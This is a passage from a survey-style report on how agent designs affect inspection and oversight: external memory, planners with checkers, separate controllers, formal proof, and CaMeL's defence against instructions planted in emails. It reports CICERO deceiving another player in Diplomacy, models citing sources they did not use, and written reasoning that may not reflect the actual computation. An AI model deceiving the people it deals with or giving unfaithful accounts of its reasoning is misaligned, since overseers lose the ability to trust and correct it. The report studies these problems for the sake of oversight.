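Agents can also store records of their past work and retrieve them for similar tasks. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use such records. Some records were step-by-step histories of earlier successes, and others were short summaries of lessons learned. The researchers emptied the records, scrambled them or replaced them with irrelevant ones, then measured how often the agent succeeded.

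Agents often did worse when the histories were damaged. On simulated household tasks, agents built on GPT-5.2 succeeded 75.4% of the time, but only 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps in histories from the agents' own earlier runs. Damaging the summaries usually made little difference. With Qwen3-235B, the success rate on the same tasks was 78.4% with intact summaries and 77.6% when the researchers replaced them with strings of meaningless symbols. Damaged summaries made little difference even to agents that had only summaries.

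The agents may have used the summaries, because a steady average can hide changes in both directions. In one shopping task, an agent followed stored advice about incomplete search results and told the user that it had found no Anker chargers. Without the advice, it listed several with their prices. Running one task repeatedly with and without the record, as with the director's note, would reveal such effects. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) builds this comparison into the agent's memory, scoring each record by how much the agent's task score changes when it has the record.

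Asking the model to cite its sources is easier, but the model writes the citations too, so they may not show where its answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the statement causally depended on the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model might answer from its weights and then attach a document that happens to agree.

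Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that adding a few words to a document can make a model cite it in place of another source. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Such additions moved 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, were no less susceptible overall.

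Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful. Their test supports only the narrower claim that matching words can attract about that share of citations. It doesn't measure how many of the original citations pointed to a passage the model had not used.

### Labelling memory inside one model

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, tried to separate memory from reasoning without adding a separate store. They had GPT-4o write step-by-step solutions to questions from three benchmarks and label each step as memory or reasoning. It phrased each memory step as a factual question, such as what the Roman Colosseum games were, and a second call to GPT-4o supplied the answer. The researchers then trained smaller models on these solutions, with special markers before each step to show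 its type.

The trained version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.3% on the three benchmarks. The same model scored 63.5% when it was only prompted to reason step by step, and 78.7% with the best rival training method. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 84.2%. GPT-4o classified most of the trained model's mistakes as reasoning errors: 98.3% on StrategyQA, 78.4% on CommonsenseQA and 78.9% on TruthfulQA.

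A developer relying on that split would work on reasoning before adding facts, but the split is less clear-cut than it looks. In the paper's example, a model was asked where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and it chose a department store instead of a bank. Jin and colleagues count this as a reasoning error because the facts the model recalled were true. But the recalled facts they print mention department stores and malls, not banks, so the error could equally be a failure to recall the fact the model needed.

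Jin and colleagues also say that the labels make the model's reasoning transparent. But like the clinic assistant's headings, the labels only mark text that the same weights write. The model can still recall a fact during a step it labels as reasoning, or draw a conclusion during a memory step. When GPT-4o-mini checked the labels, it agreed with 89% to 94% of the memory labels but only 71% to 78% of the reasoning labels.

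The benchmark gains don't show that the labels reflect a real division either. When the researchers shuffled the labels during training, the Llama model's average fell only from 82.3% to 79.8%, so most of its improvement over prompting did not depend on correct labels. The labels make the text easier to read and sort, but they don't show whether a recalled fact mattered to the answer.

### Moving facts out of the weights

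A retrieval log would be more informative if the weights held fewer facts, because retrieval would then be the model's only source for many of its answers. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to make the weights store fewer facts during training. Later work calls their design a limited memory language model.

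They first had a smaller model go through Wikipedia and mark specific facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth. Each fact became a database entry with a subject, a relation and a value, and the training text gained a lookup request at that point. The model then learned to predict the text as usual, except that training ignored its predictions of the values that came back from the database:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

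Here $M$ is the set of positions that hold returned values. Training rewards the model for requesting the right fact and continuing the text well, but not for memorizing these values. When the model runs, it writes a human-readable request, and software finds the closest entry and adds its value to the context.

An engineer deletes a fact by removing its entry. On a test with invented authors, the model's answers after such deletions were statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never learned the facts, and its other abilities did not suffer. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues acknowledge that some facts stay in the weights.

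*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the design more capable by replacing the readable request with a row of the model's own activations. The software inserts the retrieved words into the text the model is writing. Those words are still readable and each entry is linked to a source document, but an inspector can no longer read what the model searched for.

Co-LMLM, with 360 million weights and a database built from Wikipedia, answered 21.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. The earlier design answered 5.6% at the same size, and an ordinary model trained on the same text answered 0.3%. A version of Co-LMLM trained on more text scored 21.7%, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

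Without its database, Co-LMLM's score fell from 21.2% to 0.7%. By the formula Bürger and colleagues use for influences on an answer, the database contributed to at least 97% of its correct answers. On T-REx, where the model completes simple factual statements, the score fell only from 47.4% to 27.4%, so the minimum is 42%. A log is therefore much better evidence that the model used a retrieved fact when the fact is obscure than when the model still knows it or can guess it from the sentence. Feldman and colleagues also found that the model's wrong answers about less famous subjects usually came from retrieving the wrong fact and rarely from misusing a correct one. An inspector can spot a wrong retrieval in the log.

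These models are very small, and the facts they move out are mostly the kind found in an encyclopedia. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a frontier model, or for knowledge that doesn't fit into short entries, such as how to judge whether a file is safe to delete.

### A memory that learns while the model runs

Titans, a design from Google Research, takes nearly the opposite approach. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small network whose weights keep changing as the model reads. This network is the memory, $\mathcal{M}$. For each token, the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory learns to produce the value when given the key. Its error is

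$$\ell = \lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

and it updates its weights by

$$\mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ measures how surprising the token is, so unexpected input changes the memory more. $S_t$ carries over some surprise from earlier tokens, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much the memory forgets. To retrieve something, the model passes a new key through the network without changing the weights.

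A toy memory with a single weight shows why nobody can look up an item in such a store. The weight starts at 0, and the memory predicts a value by multiplying the weight by the key. With $\theta$ = 0.1 and no forgetting or carried-over surprise, storing the value 10 under the key 1 moves the weight to 2. Storing the value 0 under the key 2 then moves it to 0.4, which partly erases the first item. Someone who sees only the 0.4 can't tell which items were stored or in what order. A real memory has far more weights, so its items interfere less, but they still share those weights.

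The design can be very capable. In the hardest of three tests that hid a piece of information in 16,000 tokens of text, the best version of Titans found it 95.2% of the time, while three rival designs that also compress their input scored zero. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens. However, a very small version tested in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) stored up to 50 facts perfectly but recalled only 0% to 40% of them in free-form answers, compared with 100% for discrete external records. That version may not have matched the original. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the original paper came without code and left several design choices open.

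| | Limited memory language models | Titans |
|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Answering factual questions with a small model | Using information from very long inputs |
| Reading | The facts are plain text; requests are readable in the 2025 design but not in Co-LMLM | The memory is a set of weights with no separate entries |
| Editing and deleting | An engineer changes one entry | Nobody has a simple way to change one item without risking others |
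| Tracing a mistake | The log shows the entry that came back | An engineer can rerun the model without the suspect input |

The last row lists a partial remedy for Titans. If a developer saves the original input and regular copies of the memory, an investigator can restore an earlier copy and replay the input without the suspicious line. This can show that the line mattered, though it doesn't reveal what the memory held. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the Titans design in a system called Hope, whose memories update at different rates. A fact could affect several of these memories at once, which would probably make it harder to trace.

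### Which kinds of memory help an inspector

Readable external records improve inspection the most, particularly when ordinary software records each entry's time and source and keeps the original wording alongside any summary. They are even stronger evidence if the weights don't hold the same facts. This is the main advantage of limited memory models for oversight. Co-LMLM loses part of this advantage because its requests are unreadable, but people can still inspect its facts and their sources.

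Opaque memory makes an agent harder to inspect if it replaces text that the agent would otherwise have kept in its context or notes. The investigator can no longer read the contents, and the agent is no longer limited in how much it can compute without writing anything down. In the invoice case, the investigator could use a database to prove that the agent had received the seven-year rule, and could run the agent repeatedly without the rule to see whether it usually made a difference. With only an opaque store, she might not be able to establish that the agent had ever received the rule.

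## Separate planners and checkers

A readable memory can show that an agent received the rule about keeping invoices for seven years, but it can't make the agent follow the rule. A separate checker enforces it. The checker can establish whether a step was allowed, but not why the model proposed it.

### Proposing and testing

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a general design for such systems. A language model guesses plans and other programs, called critics, test them:

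1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A language model translates the plan into the notation that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics test whether the plan would work, for instance whether its steps are possible in that order and within the budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models themselves.
4. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, which may list every error or just ask for another attempt.
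5. The loop repeats until all the hard critics accept a plan or the attempts run out.

The guarantee comes from the hard critics, which must be sound, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks the rules. The system can still fail to find a plan, because the critics can only accept plans the model proposes.

For classical planning problems, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that checks plans written in PDDL, a standard language for such problems. A PDDL description lists the facts that are true at the start, the goal, and the possible actions. Each action $a$ has preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, and it makes some facts true, $\text{add}(a)$, and others false, $\text{del}(a)$. If $s$ is the set of facts true beforehand, the action is allowed only when $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the facts afterwards are

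$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

The checker applies this to each action in turn, then tests whether the goal is among the final facts.

Take three blocks. C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can lift one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of it, and can put it on the table or on a block with nothing on it. Suppose the model's first plan begins by lifting A. The checker rejects step 1, because C is on A. The second plan moves C to the table, puts A on B, and then lifts B to put it on C. The checker rejects step 5, because A is now on B. The third plan passes:

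| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
| 2 | Put C on the table | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Lift B | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Put B on C | B is on C |
| 5 | Lift A | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Put A on B | A is on B and B is on C, as required |

Anyone can follow the table and confirm that the plan works, but the record doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have used the error messages, remembered the solution to a well-known textbook puzzle, or been lucky on the third try.

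### What checkers added, and what later models do alone

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans by themselves. When GPT-4 criticized its own answers to problems like map colouring, its results got worse because it failed to recognize correct answers and replaced them. Outside checkers helped a great deal. The table gives the share of problems solved in three sets of tests. Logistics problems involve moving packages by truck and aeroplane. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block, which make no difference to a conventional planning program.

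| | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, with one example | 34.3% | 14% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4 with VAL, up to 15 rounds | 82% | 70% | About 10% |
| o1-preview alone | 97.8% | 94% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | Not reported | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with a planning program | Not reported | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-3-flash alone | Not reported | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Gemini-3-flash with a planning program | Not reported | 97.5% | 97.3% |

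The first row comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). The study also gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 of them found a valid plan.

The improvement with VAL doesn't establish that GPT-4 understood the error messages. A sound checker raises the score just by allowing more attempts. If a model had an independent 35% chance of solving a problem on each try, it would succeed within 15 tries 99.8% of the time, even if the only feedback were "try again". GPT-4 did worse than that, so its attempts were not independent, but its score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the error messages and how much from the extra attempts.

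Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues had the same difficulty with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). On 110 harder Blocksworld problems, each needing at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6% alone and 98.2% with a checker, but the cost rose from $52 to $139. They say they don't know how the model used the checker's criticism. They also gave o1-preview 100 impossible problems, and it wrote a full plan for 54 of them. A sound checker would reject all of those plans, but it couldn't tell the user that no plan exists.

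Language models can now solve hard planning problems, so the claim that they can't plan is out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models without tools on 360 new and much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced every name with a random string. GPT-3.5 had solved none. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on modest hardware and used far less energy than the language models.

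These results weaken the argument that a model needs a separate planner to plan well, but there is still reason to use a checker. Gemini failed on 115 problems, and some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, which would be tedious to check by hand. Corrêa and colleagues relied on VAL to tell which plans were valid.

The planning program in the table finds plans rather than checking them. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models translate each problem into PDDL and correct the translation, then used a conventional planner to find the plan. This improved GPT-5.4's scores enormously but didn't improve Gemini-3-flash's. GPT-5.4 scored oddly low on its own, falling below o1-preview's earlier result on Mystery Blocksworld, so the way it was run may explain much of the gain. Another model judged the answers,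 but its verdicts on the same plans varied by at most 12 percentage points, too little to explain the gap.

An investigator can learn more from this second design than from proposing and testing, because the planner is an ordinary program. She can rerun its search and see which alternatives it tried. This shows her how the system chose the plan, provided that the PDDL described the right problem. With a checker alone, she knows only that the model's plan passed.

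### A planner made of language models

Some planners divide the work among several calls to a language model. The Modular Agentic Planner, or MAP, comes from Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*. *Nature Communications* later published a version as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. Its starting point was that GPT-4 would often plan a route through a door that didn't exist, yet could recognize the same move as impossible when asked about it separately. MAP therefore gives the jobs to six modules, loosely modelled on functions of the brain's prefrontal cortex:

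- The task decomposer sets an intermediate goal.
- The actor proposes two possible moves.
- The monitor checks the moves against the rules and returns any errors to the actor.
- The predictor works out the situation after each move.
- The evaluator estimates how many steps would then remain.
- The orchestrator decides whether the system has reached the goal.

In the full version, the modules look two moves ahead, and the system picks the move with the best predicted outcome. All six modules are GPT-4 with different instructions and examples. Mondal and colleagues compared MAP with GPT-4 asked directly and with several rival methods, including worked examples, written reasoning, a debate between copies of the model, and tree of thoughts, which also explores several continuations. The best rival differs from row to row.

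| Share solved | GPT-4 asked directly | Best rival | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 3 disks | 11% | 46% | 74% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 4 disks | 2% | 5% | 24% |
| Shortest four-step route through rooms | 20% | 50% | 95% |
| Route after the rewards change | 31% | 54% | 48% |
| Logistics | 7% | 17% | 24% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2% | 10.6% | 27.4% |
| Everyday questions needing several steps | Not reported | 84.7% | 87.7% |

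MAP's task decomposer was given a description of a good strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. When competing methods were given the same description, the best of them solved 50% of the puzzles, so the strategy doesn't explain most of the difference. The monitor mattered most, because without it MAP solved only 27% of the three-disk puzzles and 31% of its moves broke the rules, compared with none with it.

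For puzzles that needed four or five moves on average, MAP made about 149 calls to GPT-4 and used 109,000 input tokens per problem, compared with one call and about 800 input tokens for GPT-4 with worked examples. A version of MAP that stored and reused repeated results did equally well with 42 calls.

Splitting up the work also made mistakes easier to locate. In one set of 24 puzzles, MAP failed six times. According to the logs, the actor and the evaluator each made a mistake in all six failures, the task decomposer erred in two, and the other three modules made no mistakes. An engineer would know which modules to improve, but not why they made the mistakes.

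The monitor is also weaker than VAL, although it does a similar job. It made no mistakes when tested on these puzzles, but it isn't guaranteed to be correct. If it rejects every proposal in ten rounds, MAP uses the actor's latest proposal anyway. For the Tower of Hanoi, a few lines of ordinary code could check the two rules with certainty.

A loose comparison with the earlier GPT-4 results suggests when each design is useful. On Logistics, GPT-4 with VAL solved 70% of problems and MAP solved 24%. On Mystery Blocksworld, the figures were about 10% and 27%. The GPT-4 versions and prompts differed, but the pattern makes sense because even a perfect checker helps little if the model rarely proposes a workable plan, and MAP's modules help it propose better moves.

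### Separating conversation from planning

A system that talks to people can also keep its plans apart from its messages. An inspector can then compare the two. Meta's CICERO (2022) is the best-known example. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Nothing binds them to their promises. Meta describes the system in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*:

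1. A planning engine uses the board and the conversations to predict what each player will do, and searches for a good response.
2. It turns the result into an intent, a list of moves for CICERO and for the player it is about to write to.
3. A dialogue model writes a message that fits the intent.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would damage CICERO's position.
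5. The engine plans again as replies arrive, and it alone chooses the final moves.

In 40 online games, CICERO scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

Suppose CICERO tells England that it will stay out of the North Sea, and then sends a fleet there. The message and the move don't show whether CICERO lied or changed its plan, but its stored intent does. If the intent already included that move when CICERO sent the message, the message was false. In a single-model agent, the closest equivalent would be the written reasoning, which may leave out the plan.

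In Meta's tests, Diplomacy experts judged about nine in ten of CICERO's messages consistent with its plan. Meta described CICERO as largely honest with the people it talked to.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute this in *AI deception* (2024). In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to attack England. It promised England help in the North Sea, then told Germany that England was expecting that help. A change of plan hardly explains this, because CICERO went on to use England's trust. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues studied two dozen more games. They translated messages into a formal notation to separate the tactics from the rest of the conversation. They found that CICERO usually outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, so it seems to have won mainly through strategy.

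Both findings could hold even if the messages matched their intents. An intent covered only the moves of CICERO and the recipient, so a message to England could match its intent perfectly and still leave out what Germany was going to do. The filters also removed messages that would have hurt CICERO, which would have included a warning to England. Checking messages against intents therefore catches false statements about the listed moves, but not misleading omissions.

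A message that matched the intent wouldn't explain it either. The planning engine's search is a program that an engineer can rerun, but it relies on neural networks to estimate how good a position is, and she can't read the reasons for those estimates.

Talker-Reasoner, from Google DeepMind, separates the two jobs less strictly. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes it using the example of a sleep coach. One language model, the Talker, replies to the user quickly. Another, the Reasoner, works more slowly, using tools, making plans and recording the user's likely goals, habits and obstacles. It stores this record, called a belief state, as structured text in a shared memory, and the Talker reads the latest version before replying.

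The Talker may therefore act on an outdated belief. If a user mentions that she has started working nights, the Talker might still suggest going to bed at eleven because the Reasoner hasn't yet updated the belief state. Developers can make the Talker wait for the Reasoner when a request needs more thought. An inspector with a log of the belief state could see that the old entry was in memory when the Talker replied, but not whether the Talker used it. CICERO's intents are better evidence because the engine that produces them also chooses the moves.

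### Formal proof

Mathematics is the clearest case where people can trust a result without trusting the system that found it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether a mathematician worked out the proof carefully or a language model guessed it.

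In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all positive integers } a, b, c \text{ and every integer } n > 2$$

A team of Claude agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build Prove2Me, the project's platform. Prove2Me kept the statements in a single tree, linked by their proofs, so that many agents could work on different branches. Anthropic writes in its technical report that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem.

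People can accept the result without reading the 13 million lines or asking Claude how it found them. Even a badly stated intermediate theorem would not undermine the conclusion. If an agent gave a theorem a misleading name, Lean would still use only what the theorem states, and the final proof would pass only if that was enough. Anyone reusing that theorem elsewhere would need to read it more carefully.

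The proof explains why the theorem is true, in the sense that each line follows from earlier ones. But it leaves out the failed attempts, and it doesn't show what in Claude's activations led it to try one approach before another.

The checker must be sound too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug in Lean that let a bogus proof of a few lines pass as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such a bug is much easier to deal with than an untrustworthy account of someone's reasoning, because anyone can run the full proof through a corrected version or a different checker without involving the model again.

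### Whether the formal version says what was meant

Lean can't check whether the theorem it receives is the one people had in mind. People can easily check this for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement takes up one line and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries.

Some mistakes in a formal statement come to light because they make it impossible to prove. Without the word "positive", for example, the statement would be false, because $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$, and no sound checker would accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone added a condition that no number can meet, such as $n < 2$ alongside $n > 2$, the theorem would be true only because it covered no cases, and a one-line proof would pass. So a person has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. In an earlier AI formalization, discussed on a forum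 of the Lean community (2025), people checked the critical statements by hand, and one of those involved called this an important part of their supervision.

The same problem affects planners. Kambhampati and colleagues want a language model to help draft the description of the actions, and a human expert to approve it once for each type of problem. La Malfa and colleagues leave the whole translation into PDDL to language models. Their planner guarantees that the plan solves the PDDL problem, but not that the PDDL problem matches the user's problem.

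Their results on trip planning show how much can depend on how a model interprets the task, which was to plan a trip to several cities with a set number of days in each. The benchmark counted a day of travel as a day in both cities, but OpenAI's models tended to count it only in the city of departure. Probably in large part because of this, GPT-5.4 got only 5.3% of the answers right alone and 3.3% with the planner. Gemini-3-flash got about 98% with or without the planner. Even a perfect planner can't correct an earlier misunderstanding of the task, and the user might have meant either reading.

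Everyday rules are often harder to state formally than Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose the company's checker allows an agent to delete an invoice once seven years have passed. The supplier issued the invoice on 10 March 2019, the company paid it on 2 June 2019, and the agent proposes to delete it on 1 April 2026. The checker accepts if it counts from the date of issue, but refuses if it counts from the date of payment, because two months remain. It works correctly in both cases, and its log would show which date it used, but someone at the company has to decide which date the rule means.

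A rule such as "delete only files that nobody needs" is harder to check, because no database field records whether anybody needs a file. A language model could judge that as a soft critic, but the check would no longer provide a guarantee, and the investigator would again have to ask whether the model's stated reason for approving the deletion was the real one.

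## Separate controllers

A controller decides which step an agent runs next, what data and permissions that step gets, and when to stop. A checker can block a step, such as deleting an invoice, but it doesn't choose the next one. A language model can make the controller's decisions in the text it writes, or an ordinary program can make them and call the model only for particular steps.

In a single-model agent such as Codex, the model's text determines the order of the steps and when the loop ends, so anything in the context can affect those choices. If a company asked such an agent to clear out its old invoices, the contents of the invoices could affect what the agent did next.

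A program could do the same job by listing the files, finding each payment date and deleting every invoice the company paid more than seven years ago. It might need a language model only to read dates from scanned pages. *HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (2026) proposes a design in which a coded planner sets the sequence of tool calls. A task with $N$ tool calls takes $N + 1$ model calls if the model chooses each step, but only two with the planner. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) points out that people can also check and approve a finished plan before any step runs, and replay it later.

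But if the company paid one invoice in three instalments, a model might detect the problem and respond with a question about which date counts, while the program would use the first date it found. Many developers therefore combine the two. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes ordinary code wrapped around a language model as an increasingly common design, though its evidence is reports from practitioners and vendors.

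### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the location of control as a central choice in designing an agent. The "cut" is the boundary between a learned model and the engineered software around it, named by analogy with Descartes's division of mind and body. The software builds the prompts, stores memories, grants permissions, retries failed steps and stops the loop. The model produces text, and it can act only through text in a format the software can parse, such as a tool request. If the cut is strong, the model has information about a permission or a time limit only when the software writes it into the prompt.

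Prediction developed in the brain to help control the body, and the parts that predict are closely connected to the parts that move muscles and store memories. Language models learn to predict text first, and developers add control afterwards. The essay doesn't conclude that AI should copy the brain. It also doesn't contradict Fedorenko and colleagues, since a brain can process language separately and still connect prediction closely with action.

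According to the essay, the separation has several benefits. Human writing records the results of trial and error, so a model trained on it has learned a good deal about how to break down a task. The model can pass work to tools, for instance by writing code for a computer to run, and people can test the results. Developers can also log or limit the model's requests, or confine their effects, without retraining the model.

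The drawbacks come from the same interface. Small changes to a prompt or to the format of a tool request can change what an agent does, even when the task is the same. An agent may therefore seem less capable than it is until someone improves its software, which makes safety testing harder. The interface also limits what information reaches the controller. For example, a model's uncertainty about whether a file is safe to delete reaches the controller only if it appears in the model's text or in a tool request. A model trained on records of other people's actions may also wrongly predict the results of its own.

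The essay also warns that the interface can seem easier to interpret than it is, because tool requests and written reasoning arrive through the same channel. An inspector can rely on the log to show which tool requests the model made, but the reasoning next to them may not reflect the model's internal computation.

The separation between model and controller can weaken even if the software stays the same. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on whole tasks that involve tools, so the model itself learns when to retry, what to save and when to stop. The essay predicts that this will continue unless people resist it, and that it will make agents more capable but harder to oversee from outside. The opposite course is to reserve the authority to act for people and use models only as advisers, although people may rely too heavily on their advice. The essay reports no experiments of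 its own and leaves open whether keeping control outside the model limits what an agent can do. If control moves into the weights, a log of tool requests will look much the same, but fewer of the decisions behind those requests will follow rules that anyone can read.

### The Structured Cognitive Loop

Kim (2025), in *Structured Cognitive Loop for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents*, proposes a simple agent with a strong cut. It works in a cycle:

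1. The software retrieves the current state of the task from an external memory.
2. The model proposes an action in a fixed format and cites the stored facts that support it.
3. The controller checks that the memory contains what the action requires and that the agent hasn't already done the same thing. It can approve the action, postpone it or ask the model for more information.
4. The software carries out an approved action and stores the result.
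5. The controller stops the loop if the agent has reached the goal or used up its budget.

Kim compared this design with four agents that rely on the prompt for most of their control. Each agent ran 360 episodes, split evenly among three kinds of task that Kim designed: choosing a travel destination by temperature, drafting an email and sending it only if the recipient was in the contacts, and generating an image only if a condition was met. Kim's agent succeeded in 86.3% of episodes and made 0.47 redundant tool calls per episode. The other agents succeeded in 70.5% to 76.8% and made at least 0.89 redundant calls per episode.

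Kim acknowledges that the test is small. The episodes came from only 12 templates per task, and nearly all used the same language model. The tasks also depend on simple conditions, which suits a controller that checks conditions. The separation may not explain the whole improvement, because Kim also instructed the model to base its proposals on stored evidence and credits these instructions with part of a drop in unsupported statements. On the travel task, the agent succeeded 78.6% of the time without the controller and 80.1% without the external memory. Each part therefore probably helped, but it is unclear by how much, because Kim gives the complete system's score only as an average over all three tasks.

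### One agent or three

*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared three designs for an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the first, a single model planned, acted and kept its own memory. In the second, a partial split, a planner and an executor shared a memory. In the third, a full split, the planner, executor and memory were all separate.

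The test was MCPBench, probably the MCP-Bench that Wang, Chang and colleagues built, which connects agents to 28 live servers offering 250 tools. Each arrangement attempted 15 tasks at each of six levels, from 6 to 25 distractors, for 270 attempts in all. The quality scores below run from 0 to 10.

| | Single model | Partial split | Full split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter accuracy | 8.08 | Not reported | 7.12 |
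| Tool appropriateness | 7.80 | Not reported | 6.94 |
| Grounding | 7.49 | Not reported | 7.37 |
| Dependency awareness | 5.95 | Not reported | 5.67 |
| Planning effectiveness | 4.77 | Not reported | 4.63 |
| Time with 6 distractors | 71 s | 108 s | 189 s |
| Time with 25 distractors | 231 s | 244 s | 260 s |
| Growth in time | 3.24 times | 2.26 times | 1.38 times |

Sompalle concludes that a single model is better with little distraction and a full split is better with a lot. The scores give some support to the first claim, though three of the five differences are below 0.3 points. The second claim rests only on how quickly the agents slowed down. Sompalle's slides show no quality scores for high levels of distraction, and the paper's abstract credits the full split only with more stable latency. The single model was still the fastest with 25 distractors. If both agents kept slowing at their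 average rates, the full split would overtake it at about 31 distractors, beyond the range of the test.

The partial split did not come first on any of the quality measures, and Sompalle advises against it. All three arrangements completed every task, so the choice affected only quality and speed. With 15 tasks per condition, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Sompalle suggests that the single model did well because it could see the full record of its own tool calls and use it much like written reasoning. If so, a split can lower quality by keeping useful information from the planner. But this probably depends on the system, since *AgentArch* (2025) found that the best arrangement varied with the model and the task. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a perfect score on AndroidWorld, a test of operating a phone, for a system divided into five components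 that call a language model and three that are ordinary code. This shows that a divided system can do very well, though a single model might have done the same.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, gives a program much more control. DeepMind designed it so that text an agent reads while working, such as an email, can't give the agent new orders. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work:

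- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request but never the contents of emails or files. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
- The reader is a second language model, which reads those contents but has no tools. It returns only the piece of information the program asks for, such as a name or a date.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others.
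- Policies are short functions that the interpreter runs before a tool call. They examine the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allow or deny the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the invoices that the accounts department listed in its last email, provided they are old enough. The planner might write:

```python
email = get_last_email(sender="accounts")
numbers = ask_reader("List the invoice numbers", email)
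for number in numbers:
    paid = look_up_payment_date(number)
    if older_than_seven_years(paid):
        delete_invoice(number)
```

The email can affect which invoices the program considers and which of its existing branches runs, but it can't add a step such as deleting a contract, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. A policy could also refuse the deletion unless the payment date came from the company's database.

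This gives an investigator help that the agent's written reasoning can't. Gema and colleagues found that models were less likely to acknowledge an influence when it came through a tool. With CaMeL, the email had no influence on the plan, so the investigator doesn't need the model to acknowledge one. To find out why the planner included a deletion step, she can concentrate on the user's request, the planner's standing instructions and its weights.

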